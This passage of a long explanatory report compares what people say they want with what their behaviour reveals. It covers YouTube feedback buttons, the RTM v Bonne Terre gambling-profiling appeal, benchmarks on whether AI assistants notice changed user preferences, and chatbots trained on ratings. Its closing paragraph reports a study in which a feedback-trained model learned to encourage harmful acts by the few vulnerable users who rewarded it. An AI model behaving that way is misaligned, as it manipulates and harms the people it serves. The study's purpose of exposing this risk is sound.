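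The 39% comes from pairs of videos that a computer model had helped select for the assistants to review, so it is not typical of YouTube. Mozilla used its model to estimate a rate of about 2.3% across all recommendations to the group that sent no signal. It is also unclear what a perfect score would be. One volunteer rejected a video about horror films with scary twist endings and later got one about scary opening scenes. Mozilla counted this as a failure, but someone could be tired of twist endings and still like horror.

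In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a YouTube spokeswoman replied that the site's controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason to interpret one click narrowly, which would also protect someone who pressed the button in a bad mood and later wanted the topic back. But people who do want to block a topic could be given a separate control, and the echo chamber concern is a weaker reason for not offering one. People also give more feedback when it is convenient. Among volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 for those who had only YouTube's own menus.

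### Why platforms rely on behaviour

Platforms have good reasons not to base their feeds entirely on surveys. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, and people's answers can mislead as badly as their behaviour. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) strongly criticise relying on revealed preferences, but they also say that fully replacing behaviour with stated preferences "is not a solution", because people often can't explain what they prefer. This objection applies more to asking people for their reasons than to asking whether they want to see less of something.

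Morewedge and colleagues note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix recommends. They interpret the lists as showing what users think they should watch, and the streaming as showing what users want at the time. But some users may be saving a demanding film for an evening when they are less tired, and others may just like to think of themselves as people who watch such films. Many subscribers would be irritated if Netflix played the next film on their list every night.

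Netflix once predicted users' ratings. According to Gorman and Armstrong, it found behaviour more useful for its business and moved to engagement, then eventually to retention (whether subscribers stay). Retention is better evidence than viewing time because people don't usually decide whether to keep a subscription in the middle of an episode. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to come back. But coming back shows only that the service is worth more to the user than nothing. The user in the earlier example still opens the app when p is 0.9, though she gains only a tenth of what she could.

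Learning more from behaviour can also make recommendations more varied. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender increased engagement and moved viewing from a few big hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. The paper attributes this shift to the better system getting more precise information from limited data and so relying less on popularity. The result answers the worry that such systems push everyone towards the same hits, but it does not show whether a viewer who gave up documentaries two years ago would still come across one.

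### What courts and regulators have changed

Most recent legal action concerns compulsive use. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. It was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. Allcott and colleagues describe the case in a brief that also cites the European Commission's preliminary finding in 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act. In 2025 and 2026, American states passed 31 laws restricting phones in schools. Australia went further in 2024 with a law barring children under 16 from major platforms.

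Platforms and phone makers now offer more tools for limiting use, but according to the brief, people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Most built-in limits, including those from Apple and Google, still let people override them immediately. A short delay might work better, though nobody yet knows how long it should be. In the 2020 experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. The wait was meant to let the temptation fade a little before they decided whether to keep scrolling.

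Courts and regulators also need a way to tell an addictive feature from one that people simply enjoy, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues propose asking users what they would choose in advance. Autoplay counts as addictive if users would rather not have it tomorrow but keep watching when it is on, and as merely engaging if they would choose to have it. Courts and regulators using this test would respect people who are happy with their habits. However, the test depends on people foreseeing their own behaviour, and participants in the experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones.

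These measures do little for Li's reader, who has changed her mind and feels no compulsion. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, could incidentally help younger people in her position, because it prohibits platforms from giving under-18s algorithmically curated feeds without a parent's consent. If her feed showed only accounts she had chosen to follow, she could see conservative articles again by following Fox News. Adults on Twitter could already switch to such a feed when Milli and colleagues did their audit. The feed would still depend partly on her past clicks, because people tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them.

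## A betting company's profile of a compulsive gambler

In 2017 and 2018, the British company Sky Betting and Gaming recorded a compulsive gambler's behaviour in detail and used the record to encourage him to bet more. After he recovered, he sued in RTM v Bonne Terre, and two courts disagreed about how to decide whether the boxes he had ticked amounted to consent. The initials RTM protect his identity, and Bonne Terre is one of the firms behind the company. He is a real counterpart to the addict whose machine supplies the drug, except that the company wanted his money and was not trying to satisfy his preferences.

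### What the company recorded and sent

The company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. It used them to build "propensity models", which predict how likely a customer is to do something. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that one model disclosed in evidence predicted whether a customer who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so the marketing team could pick out people who would respond to encouragement. Another predicted whether a bingo player would try side games. The company also flagged "abnormally high activity customers" to improve its offers to them, although unusually heavy betting can be a sign of addiction.

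The company's emails to RTM offered him bonuses, invited him to try new products and reminded him how much he could have won. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reported that he received at least 1,389 of them in 2017 and 2018 and often deposited money as a direct result. That is close to the average of two a day given in UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), which cites the High Court judgment. The company then used customers' responses to adjust its marketing, in what the judge called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

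The company had a system for stopping marketing to high-risk customers, but the system never stopped it for RTM. The judge found that its financial triggers were too high for someone on his income to reach, even when he was gambling more than he had. The company instead labelled him "high-value", and when he stopped using the platform, it wanted to "win back" his custom. Its own witnesses accepted that some of its high-value customers might also be those most at risk of harm. The company suspended his account on safer-gambling grounds in late 2018 or early 2019, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

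The Guardian also reported that he had lost £46,000 and that the data about him filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. Neither figure measures how the profiling affected him. The spreadsheets included data that the company's partners had collected. Decision Marketing gives the loss as more than £45,000 over ten years, which is far longer than the period in dispute. He also gambled on other companies' platforms, though mostly on Sky's. No court has decided how much he lost because of the marketing.

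### How closely he resembles the addict

RTM gambled throughout the period and overcame his problem only by early 2019. He was therefore in conflict with himself rather than changing his mind, and giving more weight to his recent bets would only have confirmed that he wanted to gamble. The judge found that the company's data recorded "behaviour he had himself recognised at the time as harmful and out of control". Recognising this isn't quite a second-order volition, because a man can think his gambling harmful and still be content to carry on. But someone who considers his gambling out of control is probably not content with it.

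His conflict also affected how he felt about the emails. The judge accepted that he wanted them and perhaps even craved them. If the company had asked him one evening if he wanted another free bet, he might well have said yes, much as people craving a drug put a higher price on it. Asking him directly would therefore have been less of a safeguard than asking the addict who says he wants to stop.

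The machine in the addict example is meant to give the man what he wants, so it would behave differently if someone corrected its mistake about what that is. Learning what a customer wanted would not by itself have given the betting company a reason to change. Suppose an email raises the chance that a customer deposits £50 tonight from 20% to 40%, and the company keeps an average of £10 from each such deposit. The email is worth £2 to the company. If the company then learns that the customer will regret the deposit, the email is still worth £2, unless he is likely to complain, sue or close his account.

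A machine that served RTM's preferences would treat a week without a bet as some evidence that he wanted to gamble less, whereas the company treated it as lost revenue that a good offer might recover. Better models of RTM would not have solved this problem, and could have made it worse by showing the company which offers he found hardest to resist.

### The boxes he ticked

British law required the company to get RTM's consent before sending him marketing emails or storing cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action. Consent meant much the same under the earlier rules.

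According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the gambler clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account in April 2017. For three months he received no direct marketing, either because he had opted out or because he had never opted in. The company's records show that he opted in on 26 July, and the marketing emails began two days later. He did not remember opting in and believed he had switched marketing off.

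In March 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, the company asked its customers to consent again. Its records show that on 6 April RTM scrolled through the new terms and then the new privacy notice, ticking two boxes after each to say he had read, understood and accepted it. He then chose to continue with his current marketing preferences. He told the court he had not read the privacy notice, and that if he ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

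Millions of people tick such boxes without reading the text, and most of them aren't compulsive gamblers. A tick looks the same whether the customer is content to receive offers or desperate to get to the next bet, just as the doses taken by Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts look the same.

### The High Court looks behind the tick

On 23 January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM had not validly consented. She thought a customer could be bound by ticking a box without reading or understanding the terms if he freely chose to skip them, because the law should respect that choice too. But if a customer has not really thought about what he is agreeing to, his consent is valid only if he freely chose not to think about it. The company must also have adequate evidence of his consent.

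She thought the company's 2018 process made it probable that a customer who ticked the boxes had made such a choice. But that general probability could not settle RTM's case, because there was specific evidence about him. She accepted his evidence that gambling had seriously compromised his decisions, and found that he had ticked the boxes to get to his next bet. His agreement came from the same craving that the marketing fed, so it was not "freely given".

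In effect, the judge treated his conduct as evidence of his wishes, but evidence that could be outweighed. She could therefore take inner conflict into account, but she also had to decide how much impairment was too much. She acknowledged that the balance might be a fine one, and limited her decision to the facts of the case and the period in question.

### The Court of Appeal looks only at the tick

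Three judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, started from the definition of consent as an "indication" that "signifies agreement". Consent is therefore something a person does, not a state of mind. The same reading can protect customers, because someone who wants marketing emails but never indicates it has not consented to them.

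He interpreted the rest of the definition in the same way. Consent is "informed" if the company provided clear information, even if the customer did not take it in. Whether it is "freely given" depends on how the company dealt with the customer and on the general relationship between them. An employer's power over its staff might matter, but one customer's hidden compulsion does not.

Under this ruling, whether a person consented does not depend on his inner wishes, much as some economists define a preference as a pattern in choices, without reference to the mind. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding whether a company has broken the law. But the ruling does not establish that a tick reliably shows what someone wants, so it does not justify a machine that treats ticks, or bets, as proof of his wishes.

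Warby's main practical reason was legal certainty. Under the High Court's test, a company could design an excellent consent process and still break the law because a customer had an addiction it could not have known about. The problem would extend to sellers of alcohol, and to any company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer was threatening him. Warby thought legislators were unlikely to have intended a rule that companies could not comply with.

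He also found the High Court's test too vague. It implied that consent came in degrees, but gave no way to measure them and no clear threshold. The High Court judge had accepted that RTM had the legal capacity to make decisions, and the law generally holds people with that capacity to their decisions, even unwise or irrational ones.

Wiggin, the law firm that acted for the company, said the High Court had left businesses in a position "akin to strict liability", meaning liability without fault. That is partly right. A company that had taken reasonable care would still have broken the rules on marketing emails, but those rules would have given it a defence against paying compensation. The GDPR has no equivalent defence.

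The argument from certainty is strong for a shop that knows only that a customer ticked a box, but weaker for a company that tracks him closely enough to predict whether he will bet during a match. The company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, both proposed a compromise that would have dealt with this. Under it, a customer's addiction could count against his consent if the company knew about it or ought to have known.

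Warby rejected the compromise. A court would have to decide whether the addiction had impaired the customer's choice and whether the company should have realised this, and the company might have to prove that it had no reason to know. The compromise also raises a privacy problem, because a company might have to search each customer's data for signs of addiction to check that he was consenting freely, even though its right to use the data could depend on his consent. RTM argued that data revealing his gambling problem deserved extra protection.

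The two tests would give these results, assuming in every row but the second that the company's information and consent process were sound.

| Customer | High Court's test | Court of Appeal's test |
|---|---|---|
| Freely chooses to skip the terms and ticks the box | consent | consent |
| Leaves a box that the company has already ticked | no consent | no consent |
| Ticks because of a compulsion the company cannot detect | may not be consent | consent |
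| Ticks because of a compulsion the company should have noticed | may not be consent | consent, but using his data might be unfair |
| Has told the company that he cannot choose freely | may not be consent | his tick might not be "unambiguous" |

Warby raised the last two entries under the Court of Appeal's test as possibilities, without deciding them. They leave open whether a company's knowledge of a customer can limit what it may do, even though that knowledge cannot cancel a valid consent.

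### What the appeal set aside

The Court of Appeal upheld all five of the company's grounds of appeal and overturned the entire finding of liability. One ground was that the trial had been unfair, because RTM had argued that he never agreed to the marketing, not that addiction made his agreement invalid. The company therefore had no proper chance to answer the test on which it lost. The appeal judges also held that, on the High Court's own findings, he did opt in on 26 July 2017, most likely by ticking a box.

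The High Court's finding that the company used cookies to personalise its direct marketing was overturned for lack of evidence. The company had used information from cookies for adverts on social media and other websites, but RTM's complaint was about emails, phone calls and special offers. It had built its customer profiles mainly from transactions, so even if RTM had refused every cookie, the company could still have profiled him from his bets. The company accepts that the way it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate.

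The appeal judges also overturned the finding that the profiling was unlawful. The High Court judge had called the profiling "parasitic", a word that headlines repeated. She meant, as a legal point rather than a moral one, that it had no purpose apart from the data collection and the marketing, so it had no separate legal basis if they were unlawful. Once the appeal judges rejected her reasoning about the collection and marketing, her conclusion about profiling had no support, though they did not rule that the profiling was lawful.

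The case must return to the High Court, but in April 2026 the appeal judges had not yet decided how much of it would go back. They reserved two questions for further argument and left open whether they would answer these themselves. The first was whether the July 2017 opt-in, judged from the outside, was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The second was whether the High Court's favourable comments about the 2018 process amounted to a finding that it produced valid consent.

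Even if the company wins on both, RTM still has claims that it used his data unfairly and broke other rules, including limits on how much data it could collect and how long it could keep it. At trial, the company's barrister accepted that a gambling company could not rely on its commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The High Court made no finding that the company had such grounds. So far, RTM's complaint of unfairness has been about the wording of the privacy notices, not what the company could have worked out from his bets. Unless he changes his case, the courts may never decide whether a company that could see signs of compulsion in a man's data was entitled to use that data to sell him more gambling.

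## Chat assistants that act on remembered preferences

The betting company learned about RTM almost entirely from what he did. A chat assistant can also learn from what its users say, and many assistants now keep notes from one conversation to the next. Some act on those notes by answering messages, making bookings or buying things. An assistant that does this may act on a preference the user no longer has.

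### Choices compared with instructions

A user could tell the assistant what she wants each time, but her instructions may be incomplete. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

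In an experiment with 267 American adults, Ellis and Huang compared how well an AI model could predict people's choices from their past choices and from their written instructions. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their own choices still in view. They had a reason to write carefully, because the agent's picks could determine their bonus. They then chose from 13 new but similar pairs. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices from the person's first 13 choices, and another copy predicted them from the instructions alone.

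| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent given no information about the person got 65% right, presumably because most people agree about some lotteries. Giving it the choices raised this by 9 percentage points, and giving it the instructions instead raised it by 6. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, as long as they came from the more difficult pairs.

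The fourth row of the table helps explain the gap. Claude's description did about as well as the choices themselves, so a written description can contain nearly all the useful information, but most people didn't manage to write it down. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, its descriptions did no better than people's own.

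Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Many people would take a guaranteed $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but would take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility would choose the $30 option both times or the $40 option both times. For participants who showed no reversals of this kind, the agent given the instructions and the agent given the choices did about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given the instructions, but only 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more complicated preferences struggle to explain them, although their choices still reflect them.

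People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The agent based on their choices was more accurate for 46% of participants and the agent based on their instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which agent should act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically better than chance.

This is good evidence for relying on past choices, but only when preferences are stable. Sessions lasted 27 minutes on average, so participants had little time to change their minds. Predictions were also scored against people's later choices, which would be the wrong test for someone who disapproves of her own habits. If Ana told an agent to give her the novel at bedtime and then picked up the phone on 80 nights out of 100, an agent that followed her instructions would score 20%, and one that ignored them would score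 80%. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because people give too much weight to the present, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

An assistant must decide whether to follow a user's past choices or her instructions when they conflict, and models differ in how often they follow the instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A user who says she has changed her mind might therefore get a different response depending on which model she uses.

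### Simulated users whose lives change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice when a user's preference has changed. Real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changes, so the researchers used language models to simulate 360 users, each of whom talks to an assistant for six months. Their program keeps a hidden record of each user's current preferences. From time to time it generates a life event, which has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user then mentions the event to the assistant without saying that her preferences have changed. Her later conversations only sometimes reflect the new preferences.

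In one case, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia tells her assistant after a breakup that she likes its stories and imagery. Over the next two months, which include a fire at her restaurant, a heritage award and other events, the program changes her preference to step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model under test must choose between five replies, including a story about a lone advocate walking through the old city at dawn and a list of three steps for the next day. The three steps are the correct answer because the story fits the preference she had in September, before it changed.

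A wrong answer alone could mean that the model had lost all its information about her or misinterpreted the question, so the options include her old preference. If the model picks the story, it has probably retained what she said but failed to account for the fact that it no longer applies.

Li and colleagues used 60 questions to check whether people could infer a user's new preference from life events, such as working out from a fire and an award that she now prefers plans. They showed three people the user's old preference and what she had said about the life event, then asked which of the five possible preferences she now had. The majority picked the intended answer on 87% of the questions, and all three did so on 70%. Most of the changes can therefore be inferred, but these people had an easier task than the models because they saw only the relevant conversation and could tell from the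 question that something might have changed.

### How often events change what people want

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often preferences should change in the simulation. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, daily routine and risk. They also named something new they planned to do before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again.

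The researchers had complete ratings for 470 planned events that took place or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. 17.5% of events met this standard, and the ratings that moved changed by an average of 3.6 points. The share of events rises to 46% if the threshold is two points and falls to 7% if it is four.

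The 17.5% figure leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, so it does not show how many ratings would have changed without the event. Some people may have answered differently two weeks later anyway. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Their planned experiences may also have been much less disruptive than a fire or a divorce.

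Even so, the study supports relying on past preferences most of the time. More than four in five events left people's preferences roughly unchanged, even though participants had chosen the six preferences they thought the event might affect. An assistant that discarded what it knew about a user whenever she mentioned some news would usually be making a mistake. However, 59% of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that have changed, so it mostly tests the exceptional case.

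### What the scores mean

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 4,245 questions, giving them each user's full history, about as long as a 400-page book. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Models can score below 20% because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each of about 45,000 questions to five models without the user's history, and kept only the 9% that all five got wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user because the right reply would suit almost anyone. In the remaining questions, some wrong reply usually looks better than the right one, so a model that ignored the history and picked the most generally appealing reply might score close to zero.

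The 52.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant would satisfy its users in everyday conversation. Average accuracy rose by 12 points when Li and colleagues also accepted questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong. The scores are more useful for comparing models, and for comparing how well the same model handles changed and unchanged preferences.

All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed, but the average difference was small. They got 25.1% of the questions about changed preferences right, compared with 27.9% for unchanged ones. Even Claude Opus 4.5 got only 54.8% of the questions about unchanged preferences right. Much of the difficulty is therefore in using a long personal history, whether or not anything in it has changed.

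The models' errors were also skewed towards the old preference. Each question has four wrong replies, one of which follows the old preference, so evenly spread errors would land on that reply 25% of the time. All 25 models exceeded this, averaging 29.2%. The average model got about three-quarters of the questions on changed preferences wrong, so it chose the outdated reply on roughly 22% of them, compared with the 19% that evenly spread errors would produce.

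This tendency is much stronger in questions based on conversations generated by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models Li and colleagues used. For those questions, 38.2% of errors matched the old preference. The figures for the other two generators were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what evenly spread errors would produce. The overall result therefore depends a lot on the o3 questions, which make up less than a quarter of the total. But accuracy is lower on changed preferences with all three generators.

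### Remembering a preference and updating it

A smaller test gives stronger evidence that models have trouble updating to changed preferences. Li and colleagues gave 200 questions about such changes to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They first supplied the full history, then only the conversations that showed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that showed the new preference. Finally, they added one sentence in which the user says that her preference has changed and what it is now.

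| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model improved when everything but the relevant passages was removed from the history, which suggests that finding those passages was not the main problem. The added sentence, which stated the new preference, raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Both models could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event. A paraphrase that avoided the key words worked nearly as well, so the sentence did not help merely by repeating the wording of the correct option.

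Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what she wants now are separate abilities. The table also suggests a third difficulty. GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated her new preference, even though in a separate test it correctly identified which preference a reply reflected for 82% of replies. Perhaps it often chose the reply that seemed most suitable in general over the one that suited her.

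Newer models seem to do better. On changed preferences in the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 12.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.4%, both lower than their successors scored on the 200 questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On questions where all three human judges agreed on the answer, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history, and GPT-6 Astra 33%.

These failures differ from those of the machine that counts an addict's doses. In most of the simulated histories, the user expressed her new preference more often than her old one, so counting would often have given the right answer. But models were not consistently more accurate when the new preference was more frequent, and for two of the three generators they were less accurate. They also fail when the evidence is recent. In a version where the user had expressed the preference within the past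 two weeks, models still did worse on changed preferences, and by a wider margin.

### Why searching the history doesn't help

Processing a long history takes a lot of computation, so many assistants search it for a few relevant passages before they answer. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of search, each giving the model ten messages or replies from the history. Every model they tested did worse than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% on changed preferences. Giving it the ten most recent messages and replies worked no better than searching by topic, although giving more weight to recent evidence is the usual way to handle a change of mind. Ten messages may be too few to include either the event or the new preference.

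Search fails because the conversation about the life event doesn't resemble the question. When the restaurant owner asks for a boost of confidence, a search may find her earlier requests for encouragement but not a conversation about a fire. A common keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, which is lower than the 22% expected from picking passages at random.

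Asking the models to take notes didn't help either. Li and colleagues told the two newer models to read the relevant conversations, write down what to remember, and record any preference that had changed. When the models answered from their notes, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's to 42%. If a model doesn't infer from an event that a preference has changed, its notes will omit the change, and it can't reread the conversation when it answers.

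Other researchers have begun testing whether assistants notice unstated changes. *STALE* (2026) examines whether a model recognises that a new observation has invalidated an older memory and other beliefs that depended on it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) focuses on how people want an assistant to deal with them, and follows four simulated users as these preferences change. It tests four memory systems with four models and finds that none of them adapted reliably.

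### Memories that should not affect the answer

An assistant can also go wrong after finding a relevant memory. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a memory is relevant to the topic but should have little or no influence on the answer. For example, a user's fondness for a city should not affect which city the assistant names as the capital, and a preference for short emails should not lead it to omit required details from a team report. The benchmark also includes users who replace one preference with another, but the new preference appears in the conversation, so the assistant does not have to infer it from a life event.

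The two models tested differed greatly on questions about preferences the user had since replaced. Given the whole conversation, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 28% correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 78% correctly and relied on the outdated preference in 16% of cases. Adding a memory system often made the stronger model worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on outdated preferences in 41% of cases with Mem0, a widely used system that stores short facts about the user, and in 49% with another system, LightMem.

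In tests with the smaller model, a memory system called A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference for nearly 99% of these questions, but the model answered only 24% correctly. With another memory system, Mem0, it answered 53% correctly when given only the new preference and 26% when given both. The model received the two preferences as separate facts and often failed to identify which had replaced the other.

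General warnings were of limited use. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with objective evidence, but made the model 13 to 21 points worse at using preferences that were still valid. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered its average scores by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. The model needs information about which memory is out of date, and neither prompt provides it.

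### Interests that expire

A program made up the preferences of the simulated users in the last two benchmarks. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMem-v3* from more than a million records of what people did on social media, which they anonymised by mixing the histories of similar users. They then used a language model to add personal details, messages and conversations. Of 1,554 interests that lasted for some time, users kept returning to 77%, while 13% were fading and 8% were growing. The records cover only 30 days, but they also suggest that what people liked recently is usually a good guide to what they like now.

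Some interests expire. A person planning a cruise wants to read about cruises until she has taken it, and may lose interest afterwards. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants stop using such interests once they expire. GPT-5.5 relied on an expired interest in 26% of cases when it kept a written profile of the user, updating it as it read her history, and in 51% when it used Mem0. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which searched the user's files themselves, did so in 37 to 40% of cases. They could find the evidence, but couldn't determine from it whether the interest was still current.

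The written profile did better here than the full history, but note-taking made the models worse on the questions about life events. A plausible reason is that a model can drop the cruise from its profile once the user stops mentioning it, but must infer that a fire has changed how someone likes to receive advice before it can record the change.

PersonaMem-v3 also tests whether a system follows a user's request to see more or less of a topic in their feed, and whether it still does a day, three days and a week later. The eight systems scored between 73 and 78 out of 100 for ranking posts after such requests, but only 25 to 35 for predicting which post a user would engage with next. The scores come from different sets of posts, so they aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a feed with a language model could respond to a plain request much better than YouTube responded to the buttons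 Mozilla tested.

The prediction task has the same limitation as the lottery experiment, because it counts a recommendation as good if the person liked, saved or lingered over the post, even if she wishes she hadn't.

### Storing the change as well as the fact

*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory system that stores the connection between a user's old and new preferences, which is one remedy if models struggle to tell which is current. Suppose a user once preferred quick workouts alone but now prefers longer outdoor activities with other people because she has joined a hiking group. An ordinary system might store just the two preferences. TransMem also stores a record of the change, containing the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date.

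To create these records, the system looks for messages that concern a familiar topic but mention new people, activities or constraints. Once it has collected several, a language model compares them with up to ten facts from the user's past to determine whether a preference has changed. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant facts, then any records of change linked to them. A question about exercise can therefore lead it to the hiking group, even if the user doesn't mention hiking.

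The researchers tested TransMem on an earlier version of PersonaMem with two Qwen models. It had the best overall score of the memory systems they compared, 1.8 to 4.8 points above the next best. A version without the records of change did worse in every setting, so the records contributed to the gain.

TransMem had a clearer advantage in applying what it knew to a new situation than in identifying the user's latest preference, where one would most expect it to help. On the 689 questions about the latest preference in long histories, it scored 56.8% with the smaller model, compared with 56.6% for a simple search. With the larger model it scored 69.2%, slightly behind the best rival's 70.5%. The larger model was much better at tracing how a preference had changed when it read the entire history (78%) than when it used TransMem (62%). However, its overall score was lower when it read the entire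 history, and it had to read far more text for each answer.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, tried a similar idea in a system called EvoMem, which logs every significant change to its memory with the earlier version, the reason and the evidence. The log raised average performance by a modest 1.5% on tests covering software, computer commands and personal preferences. But Xu and colleagues give a good reason for keeping old versions: a new rule may not replace the old one everywhere. Someone who starts asking for brief answers at work may still want long ones when planning a holiday.

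A record of a preference is still useful after the user withdraws it, because without one nothing stops an assistant from suggesting the same thing again in different words. But if the record isn't marked as withdrawn, the assistant may act on it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a system that marks such preferences as retracted. In one example, this let an assistant recognise and reject three differently worded suggestions based on a withdrawn preference. *PACMI* (2026) adds that one change can make other memories unreliable, such as restaurant suggestions or assumptions about the user's commute, so the system should check those too.

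All these systems still depend on detecting the change. TransMem uses a language model for this, and the tests with life events show how often language models miss changes that a user has not stated. Since one sentence from the user helped so much, the assistant could ask. If about 17.5% of events change a person's preferences, asking after each event is worthwhile when acting on an outdated preference is more than about six times as bad as the bother of a question. That is probably true of booking a holiday but not of choosing the tone of an email. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a more selective approach, in which the assistant adjusts its strategy to how reliable each stored preference still is.

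Asking the user works best when they have changed their mind. HorizonBench gives each simulated user exactly one current value for each preference, so none of them can want one thing while wishing they wanted another. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to suggest novels instead of videos in the evening, then asks for videos three nights later. A system that keeps only her latest preference will go back to suggesting videos. One that logs changes will also record that she switched back. If this happens every week, the pattern in the log will look much more like an inner conflict than a series of changes of mind. The assistant would still have to decide which request to follow, but it would have a reason to ask her about the pattern.

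## Companion chatbots tuned to immediate approval

A chat assistant that remembers nothing about its user still acts on learned preferences, because its developer trained it on other people's ratings. Those ratings help determine how warm it is and how readily it agrees, which matters most when people use it for company or emotional support. A third of the British adults in the main trial described below had used AI this way in the previous year, and far more of them had used general assistants such as ChatGPT than companion apps.

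### What a rating records

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text, then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and say which is better. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these judgements. The chat model then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers can also train on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, which they collect for free.

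A rating is a choice someone makes after reading one reply or having one conversation. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a warm reply to a plain one. Under the noisily rational choice model, the warm reply leads by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the same raters had first used both kinds of assistant for a month, perhaps only 52 would still prefer the warm reply, reducing its lead to ln(52/48), or 0.08. Training uses the first figure because nobody collected ratings after a month of use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that most of the data developers use for such training captures short-term preferences.

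In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if it supported them. The model gave responsible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encourage them, while still advising everyone else properly.

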